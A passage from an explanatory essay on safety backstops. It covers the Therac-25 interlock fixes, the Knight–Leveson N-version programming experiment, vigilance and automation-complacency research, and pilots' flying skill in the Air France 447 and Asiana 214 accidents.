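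Suppose a machine fires 100 pulses a second. It would deliver 30 pulses in 0.3 seconds, so stopping after the first would cut the dose to a thirtieth. A burst of 25,000 rads would become about 830, still several times a normal treatment but far less likely to kill when concentrated on a small spot. The circuit would also limit the dose whatever had gone wrong in the software, including errors that nobody had found.

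Like the older checks, this circuit took its readings from the ion chambers. Detecting that a pulse is above a limit is easier than measuring a very large dose, but it requires a chamber in the beam. The turntable's third position had none, which is a good reason to have a turntable interlock as well. AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the whole set of changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima overdose if they had been installed.

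After that overdose, the FDA concluded that it could not rely on software alone to make the machine safe. The director of its radiological products division wrote in an internal memo of 18 February 1987 that the agency could not find every way the software might fail. It could reasonably expect AECL's plan to correct the errors behind the Tyler accidents, but the plan gave little assurance about any others. The agency already knew of two more. Some editing keys could start the beam if the operator used them after giving the command to fire. If the prescribed dose was very low, the program could also substitute a different value without telling the operator.

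The FDA told AECL on 10 February that its plan was insufficient without a hardware interlock on the turntable. It asked the company to advise clinics to stop routine treatment, and Canada's health authorities took similar action. The advice stayed in force until August. AECL had announced on 3 February that it would fit a hardware interlock and the potentiometer, about 17 months after the Hamilton consultant proposed a potentiometer.

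The FDA had further reason for caution in the summer of 1987, when a reviewer noticed that AECL's test data, meant to show that the editing error was fixed, appeared to prove the opposite. AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. The hardware also needed checking. AECL had confused high signals with low ones in its description of the turntable circuit, and the FDA questioned the reliability of the potentiometer design. But Leveson and Turner point out that hardware usually has far fewer ways to fail than software, so engineers can protect against hardware failures more easily.

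The final plan, in July 1987, kept the single-pulse circuit and added interlocks to stop the beam if the turntable was in the wrong place. It also required the operator to re-enter the treatment after any fault in the dose-measuring system. A further safety analysis, finished in November 1988, led AECL to back up the code that swept the beam and selected its energy with interlocks that worked without the computer. A consultant had inspected that code and found no errors, but it was too complicated for him to be confident there were none. AECL did not add such interlocks for the code that shut off the beam, which the analysis called straightforward. Leveson and Turner doubted that any part of such a program was straightforward.

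### Whether a second program could have served instead

A second program is an alternative to a hardware interlock. One programmer writes the software that runs the machine, another separately writes a program to check it, and the machine stops if the two programs disagree. In N-version programming, several independently written programs run together and the machine follows the majority. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used pairs of programs to control some of its wing surfaces, and Swedish railways used a pair for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Turning off the beam would be a similarly safe response for a radiotherapy machine.

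In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs for the same task fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work together. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

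The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed in about 7 of every 10,000 cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times in the million cases. This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

The published counts also allow an estimate of q, the backstop's chance of missing a failure. Testing a program by itself would give a q of about 7 in 10,000. But on cases that another program had failed, a program failed about 185 times in 10,000, or 26 times as often. A second program would still have been a useful backstop, catching about 98 in 100 of the first program's failures.

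Some of the shared failures came from the same mistake. A programmer could check whether three points lay on a straight line by calculating the angle between them, which would be 0 or 180 degrees if they did. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment, calling the programming casual and the 200 trial cases inadequate. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that they had kept the trials short to avoid filtering out the shared errors they wanted to study. Inexperience did not explain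 the result either, since one participant with more than ten years of professional programming had errors that coincided with those of a student who had none.

The critics also cited a UCLA experiment in which programmers had rarely made identical mistakes. Knight and Leveson answered that different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA researchers had not measured how often this happened. A NASA study of 20 programs did measure it and also found that failures were not independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part in that study, which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues later published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991).

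Mark Joseph, another critic, raised an objection more relevant here. He argued that if most of the programs fail but give different wrong answers, the system can detect the disagreement, so this should not count as a complete failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has still failed. That is true of an aircraft's flight controls, which have to keep working, but it is less convincing for a radiotherapy machine, where stopping usually only delays treatment. The experiment may therefore overstate how often a second program would miss a dangerous error in such a machine.

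The extra programs still helped in the experiment. When three of them voted, the average failure rate fell from 7 in 10,000 to about 4 in 100,000, though it would have fallen to roughly 1 in a million if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one small problem they had studied, and wrote that N-version programming might still work if engineers allowed for shared failures. Claims that it can achieve the extremely low failure rates required in aviation are much harder to justify. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no practical experiment could establish independence at that level.

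A second program might well have prevented the last three Therac-25 overdoses, since another programmer would have been unlikely to make the same mistakes with the flag and the counter. But if it had read the dose from the same ion chambers, it would have received the same false low reading, and it would have relied on the same switches for the turntable's position. A good backstop would have needed its own sensors and its own way to stop the beam, so AECL would have had to build much of a hardware interlock anyway.

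Cost was one of the main obstacles to writing several versions of a program, and language models have reduced it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using the models to produce many versions from one specification. These versions still need testing for shared failures, as the students' programs did.

### Leveson's review and the current rules

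In her 2017 review, Leveson reported that radiation overdoses had continued, some on machines whose operators could not see or respond to error messages. She had taken part in many investigations of software-related accidents or read their reports, and in every case someone had used a probability estimate to persuade decision-makers that the accident could not happen.

She recommended the approach of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, which bases safety decisions only on verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests, and not on predicted probabilities. Before the program began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. From then until 2017, it lost none covered by the program. At the old rate, it would have lost about 18 in those 54 years, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. But the record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from banning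 probability estimates and how much came from the program's other measures.

Leveson was less impressed by the rules for medical devices. She praised the FDA's original response to the Therac-25 but called its later follow-through weak. She also thought the agency put more emphasis on reporting accidents than on preventing them. She warned that companies may do less for safety if they feel that meeting a standard fulfils their responsibilities, and that companies often help write the standards.

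The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes the international safety standard for radiotherapy accelerators. The current edition, IEC (2020), covers machines from 1 to 50 MeV, which would include the Therac-25. IEC (1998) already addressed the failures of the 1980s, with requirements for measuring the dose, ending the irradiation, detecting faults and using interlocks to prevent unsafe operation. IEC (2009) described its purpose as identifying the design features considered essential for safe operation.

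The United States also changed its reporting rules. At the time of the accidents, manufacturers had to report serious injuries to the FDA, but hospitals did not. A government study found that the agency learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. A 1990 law requires hospitals to report such incidents as well.

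## 1983 to 2014: Research on people as monitors of reliable machines

The Therac-25's operators were one of its last protections, but they had learned from harmless error messages to press "P" and carry on. Psychologists already had an explanation for such lapses. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), published the year AECL drew up its fault tree, argued that automating a plant can make its human operators more important and also less able to do the work that remains for them. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, writing mainly about process industries such as chemical works and power stations. Strauch's 2017 tribute, which borrowed her title, places the paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, to which operators' errors had contributed. Managers, designers and regulators were calling for people to be removed from such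 systems.

### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. They also have to monitor the automatic system and be ready to take over.

Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring. She cited laboratory studies for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer runs the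 plant because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking manual control requires skill, and skill decays without practice. Experienced operators change a plant's output with a few well-timed actions, and it settles smoothly at the new level. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings around the target. After a long time only watching, an expert may perform like a beginner again. If the readings then swing after a takeover, they will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the controls.

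Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have.

Even a well-practised operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for that and must act on very little information. The plant is also likely to be behaving strangely, since otherwise no takeover would be needed. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, although automation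 has reduced the chance to practise.

Operators learn on the job by handling frequent alarms, and they don't get that training at a plant that hardly ever needs them. The most successful automation may therefore need the most spending on operator training. In the terms used earlier for a backstop, the chance that the person misses a failure (q) tends to rise as the chance of a failure (p) falls.

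The paper relies on reasoning and contains hardly any measurements. Each step is plausible, but Bainbridge did not estimate how much q would rise, which determines whether a more reliable machine is safer.

### The vigilance experiments

The half-hour limit comes from research that began during the Second World War. British aircrews using radar to look for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more and more signals as a flight went on, despite their training and obvious motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a pointer moving around a clock-like dial and report when it occasionally made a double step.

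*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review from the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments confirmed the decline, which was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

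These results are less dramatic than Bainbridge's wording. Performance usually falls to a lower level and stays roughly there. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, presents results from three laboratories in which about 30 signals appeared each hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just over 50% within two hours. People who miss nearly half the signals are a poor backstop, but participants across the three laboratories were already missing 15 to 33% when they were fresh.

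The decrement also does not appear in every task. In experiments by J. A. Adams and others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, and their performance declined little or not at all, though they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, detection got worse from the first signal. An engineer could not safely use either result to predict what would happen in a particular control room.

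Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. People who miss a signal may have become worse at distinguishing it from the background, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or they may see it about as well as before but want more evidence before reporting it, which is called a stricter criterion. False alarms help distinguish the two, because a stricter criterion alone reduces both false alarms and reports of real signals. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity.

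The 2025 review leans against lost sensitivity as a general explanation. In many of the experiments, false alarms are too rare to provide much information. People may also stop looking for a while and report nothing, which can resemble a loss of sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion in the data. The remedy depends on the cause. Rewarding people for reporting doubtful signals might correct a criterion that is too strict, but it would not help someone who had stopped looking.

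### Automation complacency

People in vigilance experiments search for signals themselves, whereas an operator in an automated plant watches a machine that does the searching, usually while doing other work. Bainbridge had asserted, without citing an experiment, that operators would not monitor automatic controls effectively once the controls had worked acceptably for a long time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first experimental evidence of this. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its chance of failure warrants.

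Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others it alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine alternated.

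When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the routine was. The people in the main experiment therefore seem to have been able to monitor it, but they gave their attention to the steering and fuel, which always needed it.

The experiment compared constant with varying reliability, and the constant group included people whose routine was often wrong. It is good evidence that a machine's consistency makes busy people check it less, but weaker evidence that they miss more failures as the machine gets better. The second relationship is the one that matters for a backstop.

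*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice could not overcome it. It also found that people using imperfect decision aids overlooked problems the aids missed and followed the aids' wrong advice, and that neither training nor instructions prevented this.

### When the machine does more of the job

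Other experiments tested how well people take over when automation fails. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation (DOA), meaning how much of a task the machine does. It found that with more automation, people did better while the machine worked and worse when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended their analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, which calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

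The analysis used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand again. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of them found a decline. The pattern was strongest in experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In those, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure seems to come from only two experiments.

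The lumberjack model predicts that more automation makes people worse at dealing with failures. Most participants in the earlier studies were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with failures, and the researchers concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

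Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested a failure of the automation. The automation, a computer system that guided operators through test procedures, kept working while a valve in the plant failed to close. An aid that does more could easily help operators deal with a broken valve. The study also had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack pattern.

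The reply is convincing about the valve, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs in real control rooms, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this is still an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more generally whether laboratory results predict performance in complex systems at all, because simple and complex systems may differ in kind.

### A better machine with the same number of accidents

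Suppose a machine fails 100 times in 100,000 uses and the person watching it misses 5% of the failures. Engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable. The person now rarely sees a failure and starts to miss 50% of them.

| Per 100,000 uses | Original machine | Improved machine |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of the machine | 100 | 10 |
| Share the monitor misses | 5% | 50% |
| Failures the monitor catches | 95 | 5 |
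| Failures that cause harm | 5 | 5 |

The improvement has prevented no harm, but the number of logged catches has fallen from 95 to 5, which makes the machine look 19 times better. Someone comparing accident totals would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the engineers had achieved nothing.

A monitor cannot miss more than 100% of failures, so a miss rate of 5% can grow at most twentyfold. If the machine became 100 times more reliable, it would fail once in 100,000 uses, and harm would be at most a fifth of its original level, even if the monitor missed every failure.

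The published experiments show misses rising by much less than tenfold. In the three laboratory results above, the miss rate less than doubled, from about 15% to 25% or from around 30% to nearly 50%. If the misses in the example doubled from 5% to 10%, the better machine would cause one harm instead of five. But those experiments measured how misses changed during a session in which signals arrived at a steady rate. They did not test what happens when signals become ten times rarer.

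People are more likely to miss a signal when signals are rare. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%, and people detected a higher proportion of the larger disks when they were more common. Grier et al. (2003) write that signals typically make up 2% to 5% of events in laboratory research and may be rarer still in real work.

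Many machines fail far less often than that, and testing people at realistic rates would be very slow. With one event every two seconds and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a failure would occur about every five and a half hours, and each participant would need to watch for 111 hours to see 20. It is therefore unknown whether misses rise tenfold with very reliable machines. The 2014 meta-analysis does not settle this, because it compared machines by how much of the job they did, not by how often they failed.

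A miss rate also leaves out much of what operators contribute. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to treating people as unreliable components, because systems mostly work thanks to people adapting to things designers did not foresee. They describe anaesthetic teams that had to go through an elaborate setup of a new monitoring system before each operation so they could follow rapid changes in a patient's blood pressure. A count of caught failures would include none of this work. A manager who used only the table above to decide whether to keep the monitor would probably underestimate what would be lost by removing one.

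### Whether looking less is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, among others, objected to the way researchers diagnosed complacency. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and should look only occasionally at a display that almost never shows a fault. Even if they divide their attention perfectly, they will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the fault appears. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher has to show that the person looked less often than they should have, not just that they missed a failure.

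A simple model shows how often they should look. Let each look cost c in neglected work, let failures arrive λ times an hour, and let an unnoticed failure do h worth of damage per hour until someone sees it. A person who looks every T hours will notice a failure after T/2 hours on average, so

total cost per hour = c/T + λhT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2c/λh). If failures become ten times rarer, the best interval between checks grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so someone who was right to check every minute should now check about every three minutes. Each failure then goes unnoticed for about three times as long, but there are only a tenth as many, so the total damage falls to about a third of what it was. It would have fallen to a tenth if the person had kept checking every minute.

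In this model, sensible inattention offsets some of the improvement, though never all of it. But if a person can catch a failure only in the few seconds after it appears, the best choice may switch from constant watching to no watching as failures become rarer. Damage can then rise even though nobody has made a mistake.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of test to a flight simulation with one automated task. The best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. In an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation had followed a worse pattern. This is some evidence of complacency in the strict sense, though only for one simulated job.

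The vigilance experiments raise a similar problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that the decline in detections often reflects a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare signals are. It is reasonable to require more evidence before reporting a rare event.

Moray and Inagaki's objection is a good reason not to blame operators just for missing a failure. But the failure is no less harmful, and designers still have to plan for the higher miss rate. The objection also suggests that urging operators to pay more attention will achieve little, since those who already use their attention well have none to spare. Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

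### Reducing the need for a monitor

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to rely less on the human monitor. She thought a system should shut itself down when it detects a fault, if shutting down is easy and cheap. If a failure could develop within seconds, she thought the system needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The FDA took a similar view of the Therac-25 four years later, when it required hardware that could stop the beam without waiting for the operator.

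Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A good controller compensates for a developing fault, so the readings can look normal until the fault is beyond its control. The operator then takes over late and without warning. To prevent this, she suggested that the system should also monitor the things it controls for unusual movements.

Breaks and feedback help when a person has to keep watching. Mackworth reduced or eliminated the decline with a half-hour rest, a telephone call or feedback on performance. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced it. These simple measures restore only attention, so a rested operator who has not run the plant by hand for a year is still out of practice.

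### Returning control to the operator

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators might have welcomed this, since she knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

Strauch describes a study by Wickens and Kessel in which people noticed failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. Intermittently returning control to operators can also affect how they monitor afterwards. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) lists this effect among the established findings that a model of complacency should explain.

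The automatic system usually runs the plant better than a person does. If manual control causes harm more often, each hour of practice adds some risk, while the benefit comes only if the automatic system later fails. Bainbridge's alternative was to practice on a simulator, where mistakes are harmless. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic and expensive one. Airlines have faced the same choice over how much their pilots should fly by hand.

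### Planted test items

Airport baggage screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. At many airports, software inserts a false image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. The false images make weapons seem more common and produce a score for the screener.

The vigilance research gives reasons to expect this to work. People detect frequent signals more accurately and quickly than rare ones, and feedback reduces the decline. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, several experiments found that people who trained with frequent signals did better in later tests, even when the signals had become rare. But more frequent signals also produce more false alarms, as they did in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment. At an airport, that would mean more unnecessary bag searches.

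Planted items are also staged failures, so they can measure q. In the example above, ten of them would probably reveal the monitor's decline. A monitor who misses 50% of failures has about a 95% chance of missing at least three out of ten, compared with about 1% for a monitor who misses 5%.

People were already proposing artificial signals in 1983, but Bainbridge warned that one version, deliberately making the computer fail more often, would cause operators to stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer gave them extra work.

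Her warning applies much more directly to a person checking an automatic system's decisions than to baggage screening, because an error planted among those decisions looks like a mistake by the system. A false image of a gun makes guns seem more common, but it doesn't make the X-ray machine seem less reliable. In the example, planting 90 errors among the next 100,000 uses would make the improved machine look as bad as the one it replaced. Revealing each planted error straight afterwards should protect trust, since the monitor can then ignore it when judging the machine. But a monitor who knows that most errors are tests may be slower to treat a real one as an emergency.

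Planted items also test only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of, so a monitor who catches every one may still do much worse with an unfamiliar real failure. Bainbridge noted the same limit in simulators, which cannot reproduce unknown faults, and recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses.

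## 1994 to 2026: Airline pilots' flying skill under automation

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only briefly, around take-off and landing. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimate that pilots use automated systems for 90% of flight time. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of how the FAA oversees pilot training, nobody had analysed industry-wide data to check that figure. Pilots are the backstop when the automation fails, so Bainbridge's argument that operators lose the skills they need to take over applies directly to them.

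In 1994, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found monitoring errors in 31 of the 37 airline accidents it reviewed. It reviewed only accidents in which the crew played a part, so the high share is not surprising, and it doesn't show that automation caused the errors.

### What the automation does

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to hold a heading and altitude or follow a route. An autothrottle adjusts engine power, usually to hold a chosen speed. A flight management computer stores the route and can direct both from just after take-off until landing. A flight director displays bars on the pilot's main screen that show which way to steer. "Manual flying" may therefore mean following those bars by hand or working everything out from the basic instruments, which is much harder.

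Flight-envelope protection works even when a pilot is flying by hand. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. On an Airbus A330 in its normal mode, computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. This protection depends on reliable airspeed readings. If the three readings disagree too much, the computers switch to a mode called alternate law, in which a warning still sounds before a stall but the computers no longer prevent one. The same disagreement may disconnect the autopilot, so a pilot can lose the autopilot and stall protection at once.

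Airlines adopted automation because it reduced pilots' workload, saved fuel and let more aircraft use the same airspace. Controllers once kept aircraft above 29,000 feet at least 2,000 feet apart vertically. They now allow 1,000 feet, and airlines require the autopilot to hold the altitude. By 2016 the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 satellite-guided procedures that rely on automation. Together, these changes left pilots with few chances to fly by hand, and almost none at cruising altitude.

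### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by BEA, the French air accident investigator, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the Atlantic 23 months after the crash.

The A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Shortly after 2:10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and autothrottle disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law.

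BEA found in a simulation that if the co-pilot who was flying had done nothing at that moment, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only slight changes in pitch and altitude. Instead he made large corrections to the roll and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds.

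The stall warning sounded twice, briefly, just after the autopilot disconnected. It began again about 46 seconds after the disconnection and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot applied full power and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled, and was soon falling at 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard.

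The cockpit displays and warnings made the stall harder to recognize. If all the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he reacted by pulling up, and the warning stopped. The flight director's bars also disappeared and reappeared several times, which may have led him to keep the nose high.

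Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand or to follow the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Both had practised an airspeed failure in a simulator, but they knew the scenario in advance. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, and again expected the stall warning. In cruise, the angle of attack is normally only about 1.5 degrees below the level that triggers the warning, a much smaller margin than at 10,000 feet.

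The accident is better evidence of missing training than of skill decay, because the pilots had never been taught to fly by hand at high altitude. BEA also had no earlier measurement of their hand flying that could show a decline. Automation still contributed, since pilots no longer learned to hand-fly at high altitude through daily practice, and BEA concluded that training had not made up for this. Long-haul flying also gave them little practice at low altitude. The co-pilot at the controls had made 16 landings in 368 hours of flying over the previous six months.

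The ice also caused a common-cause failure. It disconnected the autopilot, removed the stall protection and took away the speed readings the pilots needed to fly without either.

### Thirteen earlier failures without a crash

The BEA examined thirteen other cases in which A330s or the similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. Judged by outcomes, the pilots were an excellent backstop, since all thirteen aircraft stayed within safe flying limits and every crew eventually got the autopilot back.

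BEA found no sign that any of the crews had followed the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which was to switch off the flight directors and set a particular pitch and engine power. Four crews did not correctly identify the problem. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and crews in similar incidents often told investigators they had doubted it.

Air France, Airbus and the regulators knew before the crash that the probes could ice up. Air France had begun replacing them, and the first aircraft with new probes was ready on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. But BEA found that they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and the known failures had not caused any serious departure from the flight path. They had not noticed that crews kept failing to use the procedure.

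The thirteen cases weren't a random sample, because BEA could study only flights for which airlines supplied enough data. Even a random sample of thirteen would have been too small to support much confidence. Thirteen failures without a crash are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash rate as high as about one in five. An analyst who had checked whether each crew followed the procedure, and not just whether the plane crashed, would have found thirteen apparent failures of the backstop.

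### Asiana 214

In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) reports that three of the 291 passengers died. The automation was working, but the pilots misunderstood what it was doing.

The radio signal that guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, but the pilots could see the runway clearly and were landing by eye. They were too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a different autopilot mode, but the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, so the automation began a climb. According to the NTSB, he then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control airspeed.

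The pilot was an experienced Airbus captain learning to fly the 777, with an instructor beside him. The pilots' association AOPA explains that both expected the autothrottle to stop the speed from falling dangerously, so they turned their attention elsewhere. Even after they realized they were too low and too slow, they delayed abandoning the landing. The NTSB's contributing factors, reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation, include the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not described adequately.

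Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. In slides for its public meeting on the accident, the NTSB said that the pilot flying "lacked critical flying skills" despite his experience and that more manual flying would help. Practice might have helped him manage the descent and perhaps made him more likely to check his speed. But pilots also need to learn how the automation behaves, and manual practice would not have taught him when the autothrottle stops controlling speed.

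### Testing pilots in a simulator

Accidents involve too few pilots to show how common skill loss is. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator at NASA. Eleven said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off while following the flight director, but only two practised with both off. None practised navigating without the flight management computer.

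The researchers had the pilots fly with different amounts of automation, then navigate by radio beacons instead of the computer. They also introduced three instrument failures after secretly disabling the alerts that would normally identify them. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Flying an arrival by hand on basic instruments | More than 10 knots from the assigned speed | 7 of 48 assignments |
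| | More than 300 feet from the assigned altitude | 5 of 48 assignments |
| | Off course | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Navigating without the computer | Misjudged the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
| | Flew the wrong heading afterwards | 6 of 16 pilots |
| | Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 pilots |
| Faulty altimeter | Followed it away from the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 pilots |
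| Unreliable airspeed | Slowed until the stall warning went off | 15 of 16 pilots |

Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots had largely kept their ability to fly by hand but had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position and diagnosing faults. Only one pilot completed the navigation task without any of the errors the researchers recorded. The results fit a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and tested them after four months without flying. Those pilots had kept most of their physical skills but forgotten much of the procedural knowledge.

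The evidence that pilots kept their skill at controlling the plane by hand is weaker than the conclusion suggests. During the arrival, pilots missed 1 of 48 altitude assignments with the autopilot on and 5 of 48 with it off. The difference was not statistically significant, but sixteen pilots are too few to rule out a substantial effect. During the busy climb after an abandoned landing, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. The researchers also had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

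The third instrument failure closely resembled the one on Air France 447. All but one of the pilots worked out what was wrong, and 14 of the 16 lowered the nose when the first stall warning sounded, as the Air France pilot should have done. But only five increased power, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, including one who set it off 13 times. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better. This may be because trained responses to emergencies did not carry over well when the same emergencies came unexpectedly, as an earlier experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams found.

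The researchers also asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the navigation computer on, pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the automation lose the skills it replaces. The correlations could also arise if some pilots were less attentive in general, whether or not automation had affected their skills.

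### Other evidence on skill

In a 2010 study for the Flight Safety Foundation, which the Office of Inspector General summarizes, Michael Gillen tested how well 30 experienced US airline pilots flew by hand using only basic instruments. They needed 4 points out of 5 to meet the FAA's standard, but their average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, the loops flown while waiting to land. Yet 80% of them had said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They may have been counting flights on which they followed the flight director, which shows the pitch and bank to fly and so leaves pilots less to work out than they had in Gillen's test.

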